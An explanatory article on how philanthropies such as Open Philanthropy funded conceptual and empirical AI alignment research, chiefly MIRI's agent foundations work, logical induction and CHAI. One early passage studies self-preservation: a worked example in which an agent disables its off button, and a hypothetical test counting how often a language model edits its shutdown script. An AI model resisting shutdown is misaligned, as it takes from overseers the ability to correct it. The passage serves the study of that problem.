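# How AI Safety Funders Have Supported Conceptual and Empirical Alignment Research

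## What is conceptual alignment research, and how does it differ from empirical work?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue what their designers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of alignment research. In a workable definition from *Defining alignment research*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, research counts if its main goal is to find out how to make AI systems aligned, whatever its method. Conceptual researchers argue, define terms and prove theorems, while empirical researchers train AI systems and measure what they do. Philanthropists have paid for much of both, and the empirical work has grown far faster since about 2020.

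adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, put names to the division. Conceptual alignment research tries to state or solve alignment problems by argument, definition and mathematics. Plenty of it contains no mathematics at all: his examples include work on deception and on power-seeking, the worry that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources. Empirical alignment research (his word was "applied") trains, tests or inspects actual AI systems. Since 2020 that has mostly meant language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

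Agent foundations is the most mathematical branch of conceptual research. Its researchers try to explain how an ideal agent reasons, decides and holds goals, and in particular how an agent could do so while part of the world it reasons about. For many years their main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000. In the 2010s MIRI used the name "highly reliable agent design" for the part of the field that covers decision theory, world models, reasoning about similar or more capable agents, and uncertainty about mathematics.

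In a 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI explained why it started with theory rather than with actual AI systems. It was fairly pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers found techniques more principled than the machine learning of the day, and it preferred problems that universities and companies were unlikely to take up. In the comments under adamShimi's essay, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that its researchers had tried to sketch how one might align a very capable AI, immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, and wanted to resolve those first. He did not expect the eventual solution to look like decision theory, but he thought people confused about the basics were badly placed to find it.

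### One question, studied in different ways

Take the question whether an AI system would accept correction, meaning that it would let its operators switch it off or change its goals.

A theorist can study shutdown without any particular AI system by defining an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score and giving its operators an off button. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points, shutdown is worth 0, the operators will press the button with probability 0.3, and the agent loses 1 point for disabling the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it. The obvious fix is to award 10 points for shutdown as well. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 points, so the agent stops interfering. But it also would not give up even a fraction of a point to repair a button that had broken by accident,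 because it scores 10 either way. If the award is raised to 12, the agent does best by provoking its own shutdown. The theorist then looks for a scoring rule without these defects, or for a proof that none exists. MIRI listed a paper on this subject, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, among its 2016 conference publications.

An experimenter gives a trained language model a long programming task. Halfway through, the model finds a note saying that the operators will shut it down at the next step. She runs the test a few hundred times, varying the note's wording, and counts how often the model edits the shutdown script. Then she retrains the model and counts again. The result is a rate (say 4 runs in 100) for this model on these prompts.

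The rate may not hold for next year's model, or in a setting where resistance is more likely to work. The theorem holds for every agent that fits its assumptions, but trained networks may not maximise a fixed score, in which case it applies to none of them. For much the same reason, adamShimi thought neither kind of work could succeed alone, because theory gives no way to act on what it teaches and experiment gives no principled idea of what to watch for.

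Theory tied to neural networks falls between conceptual and empirical work. It is mathematical work whose claims researchers can compute or test on trained networks. To study whether a network will keep accepting correction, a theorist might look for a quantity that can be calculated from its weights, prove that this quantity separates networks whose deference would survive further training from those whose deference would not, and then measure it. The mathematics differs between agendas, but in each one a measurement can contradict the theory.

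### Logical uncertainty

Nobody has computed the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would say a reasoner should assign a one in ten probability that it is a 7, and that seems a good answer.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a MIRI paper, explains why, using a nearer digit. One rule of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the probability that it is a 7 must be zero by the same reasoning, so in neither case can it be 10%.

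The theory assumes, in effect, that a reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what it knows. It deals well with uncertainty that only observation can settle, such as the result of a coin toss that nobody saw. Logical uncertainty arises when a reasoner has all the information but has not had time to work out what follows. An AI system faces it when predicting the output of a long computer program or reasoning about its own future conclusions, which is how a puzzle about digits became part of an AI safety agenda.

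### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues' solution represents beliefs as prices. It starts with a slow source of proofs, such as a theorem prover that adds a few theorems to a list each day. Every day, the reasoner posts prices between $0 and $1 on mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a 10% belief that the statement is true.

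Traders are programs that bet against these prices. Each day, a trader reads the day's number and the prices so far, then issues orders to buy and sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. It can profit without estimating which statements are true. For example, if a statement and its negation together cost only 60 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of a profit.

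Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever. A trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears on the list, it might lose what it has spent. Afterwards every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. Its possible losses had a floor and its gains have no ceiling, and this is what Garrabrant and colleagues mean by exploiting the market. In symbols, a trader exploits the prices P if the set of values

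$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

is bounded below but not above. Here *T_i(P)* is the trade made on day *i*, *D_n* is the list of theorems up to day *n*, and *W* is any assignment of true and false to all statements that does not contradict that list. A market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

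It is not obvious that such a market can exist. For example, a statement might amount to "my price today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is always a price at which it does neither. Their procedure lists all the efficient traders, scales down each one's orders to keep its losses within a budget, gives less weight to later traders and to larger budgets, and adds them up into one combined trader. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and these prices prevent that.

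The theorem applies to a sequence of claims, so Garrabrant and colleagues use digits of pi at positions that grow too fast for anyone to compute the *n*th digit on the list by day *n*. If the price of "this digit is a 7" kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, for an average profit of 2 cents a share. If the price kept rising to 12 cents, a trader could profit by selling. So the prices on later and later claims must approach 10 cents, provided that these digits really are hard to predict. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the price for a single digit, such as the 10^100th, on a given day.

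*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the result, lists twelve properties that philosophers and logicians had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. The researchers had designed logical inductors for two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed. The prices converge in the limit to logically consistent probabilities. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the prices on them approach $1 at the pace the program generates them, however long the proofs are. Prices on self-referring statements also converge instead of swinging back and forth.

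Logical inductors have serious drawbacks and, according to the 2016 paper, are "not intended for practical use". Their guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can bound how long this takes. The procedure neither chooses which questions to work on nor makes decisions.

The theorem doesn't describe a neural network either. It concerns a procedure that enumerates traders, whereas a language model is produced by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce errors. Nothing in the theorem implies that the model's probabilities resist exploitation, and it doesn't address whether the model would accept correction. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for a looser kind of influence. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction is uncomputable, yet its basic recipe (consult many experts, reward accuracy, penalise complexity)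 is common in practical statistics. The researchers suggested trying a simplified inductor with a few fast traders in a narrow domain, and described the outcome as an open empirical question. A reader could therefore admire the mathematics and still doubt that it would make real systems safer. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had already raised this doubt in its reviews of earlier MIRI papers.

### What language models changed

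In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks described in plain English. Until then, researchers had no capable general system on which to test arguments about how one might mislead its overseers. Afterwards they could turn some of these arguments into experiments, including claims about deception or resistance to correction. The new models were of very little help with theorems about ideal reasoners.

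adamShimi judged that by August 2021 applied work had "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige. He recalled that MIRI had been nearly the whole field in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, *Superintelligence*, came out. He gave no counts, but his explanation for applied work's lead is plausible: experimental work uses skills that universities teach, and it suits the conferences where machine learning researchers build careers. If journals and universities give little support to conceptual research, it depends more on donors.

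### Who pays, and for what

These are the main funders, with the source of their money:

- Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, recommends grants that come mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of several recommenders.
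- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individual researchers.
- The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022.
- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British state body that spends public money on high-risk research.
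- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, combines public money with partners' contributions in its alignment grants.

Individual donors belong in the picture as well. Of the roughly $1.6 million that MIRI took in during 2015, only $167,000 came as grants.

A grant is easy to classify as conceptual or empirical when it names a project, but many of the larger grants are for general support, which the recipient may spend on anything it does. MIRI's 2016 budget of about $1.75 million covered logical induction, work on a machine learning agenda, workshops, a summer fellowship, an operations team and a larger office. An unrestricted gift of $100,000 that year paid for about 6% of everything on that list. By contrast, AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI housed, had its own earmarked pool, so its donors knew what their money was for.

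Some research is also hard to classify as conceptual or empirical. In 2017 MIRI began new lines of work that included software experiments, but on new foundations for AI, outside the machine learning of the time. Bensinger told adamShimi that he was unsure where this work belonged. adamShimi replied that his division applied to pieces of research, not to researchers, so the experiments were applied work and the rest was conceptual. That is sensible, but a funder's grant database records organisations and dollar amounts, not pieces of research. The size of a general support grant to MIRI is therefore an upper limit on what the funder spent on conceptual research through that grant, and the true figure is lower.

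## How did Open Philanthropy judge and fund MIRI between 2016 and 2020?

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four general support grants totaling about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy's staff published serious doubts about MIRI's mathematical research when they made the first grant, and still had much the same doubts when they made the largest one in 2020.

| Award | Amount | Term | How Open Philanthropy set the sum |
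|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff decision after a technical review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | About half of MIRI's annual budget |
| February 2019, with a top-up in November | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a retraining project, to pay stipends to programmers who were thinking of moving into AI safety.

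### The 2016 review

MIRI was hard to assess from outside. It was not part of a university and its papers often belonged to no established subfield, so few people had the right background to judge them. Open Philanthropy organised an extensive review, which took so much of MIRI's time that part of the eventual grant compensated MIRI for participating.

The review covered five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months, all in highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, including MIRI's then-unpublished work on logical induction. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

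Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student supplied outside reviews. No outside reviewer assessed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, but Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's agenda might matter for safety. At the end, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

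Open Philanthropy's advisors concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and the advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

The advisors also doubted that completing the agenda would reduce the risks from AI, and they generally did not think that solving its problems would be crucial. Their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Anyone who accepted this judgement in 2016 had more reason to doubt agent foundations once language models, which are products of deep learning, began to improve. But Open Philanthropy called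 its view of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued well.

A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar impressed the reviewers, whose comments on it show how much a paper's quality and relevance could differ. The paper considers a program that checks each new version of itself before installing it. Because the new version will check its own successors, the program needs some reason to rely on that version's proofs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a consistent logical system of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency. In Fallenstein and Kumar's approach, a program that can vet *n* generations of successors installs one that can vet *n* − 1, and each extra generation requires a further assumption about the existence of very large sets. They built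 the machinery for this inside a working theorem prover.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer called one paper's results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of two advisors thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. The other advisor thought it was about as promising as most safety proposals, but expected that engineers would train AI systems to reason well and then have to test by experiment whether the systems were reliable. If that was right, most of the useful safety work would be empirical.

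### Why the first grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy decided not to give MIRI enough to grow as fast as it could, mainly because it had reservations about agent foundations. That grant would have been about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, and would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the amount that best expressed its attitude. Much of the argument for giving anything was that the review might be wrong. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. If the agenda was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, since universities and traditional funders were less likely to pay for this kind of research than for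 most other kinds. Open Philanthropy also wanted the field to include some researchers who were pessimistic about standard approaches and looked for ways those approaches could fail.

Open Philanthropy also weighed considerations largely unrelated to the theorems. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention to it, and the advisors and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. In May 2016 MIRI had also announced a second agenda closer to machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate more highly. But staff worried that MIRI had little hands-on experience of machine learning, and that its undiplomatic communication had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

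The sum was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give its stronger academic grantees, although it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger case for the theory, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

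### MIRI's replies

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and said it either agreed with the criticisms or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to resolve. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), answered the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

His main complaint was about two papers on logical uncertainty. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities that respect known logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims that rule each other out never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gives a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. He was interested in how the simple method for each task interfered with the other task, and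 MIRI's attempts to reconcile the two methods led to logical induction.

He later attributed the choice of papers to an honest miscommunication. MIRI had originally offered the incompatibility between the two methods as one of its most important results of 2015, but reviewers then assessed each paper separately. Open Philanthropy had also narrowed the choice by preferring work from newer staff, because it wanted to see what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated.

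Soares had also told Beckstead in advance that there was a 20% chance outside reviewers would think "Inductive Coherence" was good on its own, and an 8% chance for the other paper. He meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence about MIRI's technical output. He was surprised when Open Philanthropy's staff gave weight to their own advisors' reviews of them, and believed the staff had understood him to mean only that the *outside* reviews would be weak evidence.

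Correctly predicting a bad review is weak evidence for MIRI, because someone whose papers were poor would make the same prediction as someone whose papers were hard to appreciate. The progress on logical induction is better evidence. Reviewers had thought the two papers' research directions unlikely to be productive, but those directions had already produced a much stronger result. That answers the criticism of MIRI's progress, but not the doubts about relevance.

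One critic at the time found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing for MIRI, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. The critic thought that if 100 hours had not persuaded Dewey, MIRI had little hope of persuading the wider field. Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had asked him which specific failure an AI system would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer. He thought he should have said at once that MIRI did not choose its problems that way.

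In his comments on the reviews, Soares said he thought both sides expected that, by default, the first systems smarter than people would reason in ways their builders had no principled understanding of. In his view, the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and how easily basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Soares thought changing this would be easier than the advisors did.

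The published doubts may have led other donors to give MIRI less. With four days of its 2016 fundraiser left, MIRI had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from its fundraisers the year before. The critic suspected that Open Philanthropy's assessment was responsible. Soares thought there could be many reasons, but he worried that donors had taken the grant as a sign to scale back, or expected Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's needs alone.

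### Dewey's argument in 2017

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts more fully, and Dewey published an explanation of his own doubts in 2017. He first reconstructed MIRI's case, which was that advanced AI will have an enormous effect and that past some point nobody will be able to intervene. On this view, builders who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should start by working out that account.

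Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that some design mistakes would be disastrous. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design would give builders the account they needed.

His first reason was that he could find no case in which researchers had used a complete description of ideal reasoning to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. He tentatively put the probability that the agenda would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, and much of that probability came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from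 the systems of the day.

Dewey also gave weight to the agenda's lack of strong advocates among AI researchers. MIRI could reply that its distance from universities put them off, and Dewey knew of a similar case. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he was fairly sure it was a significant step forward in philosophy. He did not think this explained the AI researchers' response, because the reviewers' descriptions of the papers had been thoughtful and seemed accurate, and researchers had become interested in other problems MIRI had raised, including whether an AI system would accept correction.

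After accounting for both concerns, he estimated about a 20% chance that highly reliable agent design would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming it matured and researchers did relatively little other alignment work.

However, Dewey was about 75% confident that some of the other work under way was more promising. He was thinking of training AI systems to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed one by one. It could also check with people whenever a situation was unfamiliar or its confidence was low. If this worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add, so Dewey lowered his estimate to about 10% and treated that as the figure that mattered for funding.

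Even at a 10% chance, he wanted some of the work to continue. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money would make more difference there than on a popular topic. MIRI could also use more money immediately, while much other safety research needed staff time too. He also thought it would be wrong to give very low odds, such as 1%, to MIRI's researchers being closer to the truth than he was.

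On the other hand, he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk, and MIRI's theory attracted few such people. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether its agenda would be useful, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but disputed the conclusion. He feared mistakes in small, early choices that are very hard to undo. He compared these to a choice made in the 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still finding security holes caused by that choice decades later. He thought a serious flaw was less likely to end in catastrophe than to leave a careful team aware that its system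 was misaligned but unable to fix it in any reasonable time.

Soares responded to the lack of practical examples by saying that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas AI researchers already used. He preferred to cite Shannon's theory of information, Turing's theory of computation and Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. These examples show that theory can help engineers a great deal, but they are among the most successful theories, so they are weak evidence about a new theory's chances.

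Another participant in the discussion questioned Dewey's comparison, arguing that far more people had publicly criticised MIRI's approach than Christiano's, and that Christiano's might look better only because it was newer. Dewey had admitted that researchers had done very little work on Christiano's approach.

### Why one review led to a larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI at $1.25 million a year for three years. The $3.75 million total was more than the $3 million it had declined to give in 2016.

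The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors rated the reviewer as outstanding, and the reviewer had a similar reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fit this description as well and was nearly as excited about MIRI's technical work.

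Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. But it had made the first grant largely because the people judging MIRI's research might have missed something, and a highly qualified outsider now thought they had. Open Philanthropy saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can believe this and still think the research will probably come to nothing. The review was also directly relevant to Dewey's point about the lack of advocates, although he had said he did not know how many it would take to change his mind.

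This put a lot of weight on one person, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally offer any lab a comparable grant on this basis alone. Its second reason was that it was less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. It had made few grants in the field in 2016, but had made several more by late 2017.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the annual payment was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding so that the organisation would not become too dependent on it.

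### The committee that set the 2019 and 2020 grants

For the last two grants, Open Philanthropy changed its decision process by setting up a Committee for Effective Altruism Support. The committee was meant to divide money among Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in the effective altruism community, the network of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as possible. The committee's members were a few Open Philanthropy staff and some outside advisors who knew the organisations.

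Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the committee set grant sizes. Members read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and then each voted on how to split a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the final sums. It chose an average over a majority decision to leave room for individual judgement, so a few enthusiasts can raise a grant by a lot. If four members wanted to give an organisation $5 million and a fifth wanted to give $20 million, it would get $8 million.

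Open Philanthropy said it needed such a method because it found it hard to decide how large these grants should be and did not think it was examining the organisations as closely as it ideally would. It added that individual donors sometimes seemed to believe its investigations went deeper than they did.

MIRI received $2,112,500 over two years in the committee's first round (MIRI, 2019), on top of the last payment from the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November. A much larger grant in February 2020, together with money still due from the 2019 award, brought its support to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy usually limited its support to half of a grantee's budget, and it gave no reason for the exception on its grant page.

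The larger sums did not follow from a new technical verdict either. For both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before and that the committee's combined judgement had set the amount. It reported no new review of MIRI's research on either grant page, although the reassessment promised in 2016 would have been due in 2018. The committee may have included people who thought more highly of agent foundations than the advisors did, but the grant pages don't show how members voted. Members were also judging MIRI as a whole, not one agenda. The tripling of Open Philanthropy's annual support between 2018 and 2020 is therefore weak evidence about whether its opinion of the mathematics had improved.

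### Who paid for the 2020 grant

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) puts the grant at $6,243,750, $1.46 million less than Open Philanthropy's figure. When MIRI announced the grant, it attributed the difference to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had agreed to fund some of Open Philanthropy's work.

Delo never paid it. Open Philanthropy ended the partnership after prosecutors charged him, and later said it had never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna provided all of the money for the few grants it had expected him to help fund. MIRI received the full $7,703,750, and the lower figure appears to reflect the original plan.

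### Did another grant follow?

The 2020 grant seems to have been Open Philanthropy's last to MIRI. A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists no related grants after 2020. Such lists can be incomplete, but there is also no sign of an exit grant, the final payment a foundation sometimes makes when it stops supporting an organisation.

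Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022, two years after the award, and passed its work to two teams. It does not seem to have published a decision to stop funding MIRI. MIRI may not have asked for more money, since it had received large cryptocurrency donations in 2021.

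## What other theory did Open Philanthropy fund, and what changed after 2020?

Open Philanthropy gave more money to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, than it ever gave to MIRI, and some of CHAI's questions were nearly as abstract as MIRI's. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded the university $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The award came to about $1.1 million a year, more than twice MIRI's first grant.

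Much of CHAI's planned research was about how a machine could learn what people value. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. This is hard because people are inconsistent and can only think so far ahead. A chess player who walks into checkmate probably didn't want to lose, but a machine that treated her moves as a perfect guide to her wishes would conclude that she did. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) also lists the properties of ideal value systems, trade-offs among people, and whether values stay stable over the long term as possible topics.

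Open Philanthropy made the grant because it wanted AI safety to become an established academic field, and its study of how philanthropists build fields suggested that new university centres were a common part of successful efforts. It also thought Russell was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar seniority. The merits of any particular theory had little to do with the decision. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. MIRI had to convince such advisors with five papers, whereas CHAI was granted five years of support before it had published anything as a centre.

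Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates the renewal to January 2021, several months after GPT-3 appeared. The renewal more than doubled CHAI's annual support, and Open Philanthropy intended it to expand research and student training. Open Philanthropy also made smaller awards, including one for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers that appears in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). It also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups. Good Ventures lists one BERI grant that paid for a computer cluster. For another, Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, a copy of the grant record, gives a total that Open Philanthropy updated in May 2025.

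| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Launch of CHAI, five years | $5,555,550 |
| November 2019 | Graduate and postdoctoral research, two years | $200,000 |
| Probably November 2019 | Machine learning researchers at BERI and support for CHAI, two years | $705,000 |
| January 2021 | Renewal, five years | $11,955,246 |
| Probably February 2022 | Computing cluster, through BERI | $1,126,160 |
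| After February 2022 | Internships, through BERI, two years | $1,050,000 |

These awards total about $20.6 million, compared with about $14.6 million in general support for MIRI. BERI also received earlier grants in July 2017 and January 2019. It is unclear how much of the money paid for theory, because the two largest grants supported the centre as a whole and a computing cluster is mainly useful for experiments.

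Other academic grants were just as broad. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records $1.5 million over three years for Percy Liang's research on AI safety and alignment, following a grant in 2017. Open Philanthropy hoped it would speed up work on technical problems and bring younger researchers into the field. According to Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects (2022)*, Dewey, the former programme officer who had assessed MIRI, received a smaller grant of $175,000 to continue a website explaining the risk from AI and to develop proposals for safety experiments. The website is conceptual work only in a loose sense, and is very different from theorems about ideal agents.

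### The 2021 call for neural network projects

On 28 October 2021 Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy posted a call for proposals, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, on LessWrong. Anyone could apply, including independent researchers, but their projects had to work with deep learning systems.

Theorists had little chance to change that condition. Open Philanthropy had asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a site where many agent foundations researchers publish, to comment on a draft, but told them it was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage.

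Beckstead and Bergal introduced the call, explaining that it focused on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks. Developers might train such a network by having people score its behaviour. But people may be unable to judge difficult work well enough to give useful scores, and a network can perform well in training while learning an objective that makes it behave in unintended ways elsewhere. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for projects that measured these risks, improved human feedback, studied how networks work internally, or made AI systems truthful and honest.

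This was close to the scenario in which the 2016 advisors had expected MIRI's agenda to help least. The terms also suited experiments better than a long search for the right definitions. Applicants could normally request up to $1 million over two years for a single project. They had to report every six months and could not renew the grant, although Open Philanthropy might invite the best of them to apply for larger grants. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's language models.

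A mathematician could still qualify for funding by working with trained networks. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, each with a university or research institute. They include David McAllester, a machine learning theorist in Chicago, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, one of CHAI's original collaborators. Both received money for measuring and forecasting risks. The grants from the call total $16,604,737, more than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in all.

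### The narrowing of 2024

Most agent foundations researchers would have needed another route to Good Ventures' money, and by the end of 2024 there were signs that few had found one. That December, Todd (2024) reported in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several categories of work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He wrote in a personal capacity and defined the categories himself.

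Todd said Good Ventures had stopped funding a category he called the rationality community, which included MIRI, LessWrong and some training organisations. He gave most agent foundations work as an example of a different case, in which Open Philanthropy had decided that organisations were below its funding bar "for whatever reason".

A recent decision by Good Ventures may have kept MIRI from returning, but it can't explain why MIRI's grants apparently stopped after 2020.

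Todd's claim about agent foundations is plausible, but he gave little evidence for it. He named no rejected proposal and gave no reason for any rejection. He also said that Open Philanthropy was "not infallible", so some of the rejected work might deserve funding. He guessed that organisations in all the affected groups, most of which had nothing to do with theory, had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money.

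Around the same time, a senior grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team warned people not to read too much into rejections. The grantmaker said Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities it saw, for many reasons, and that most outside guesses they had heard about those reasons were wrong. Very often, staff thought a project was good or important but better suited to another funder, or they had other priorities that quarter. Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors, some of whose money had gone to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so projects referred elsewhere often went unfunded. The grantmaker disputed that figure.

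The warning was mainly about AI policy, but it also applies to theory, so a rejected theorist could not infer that Open Philanthropy thought theory was worthless. Still, the warning doesn't contradict Todd, who had not claimed to know the reasons.

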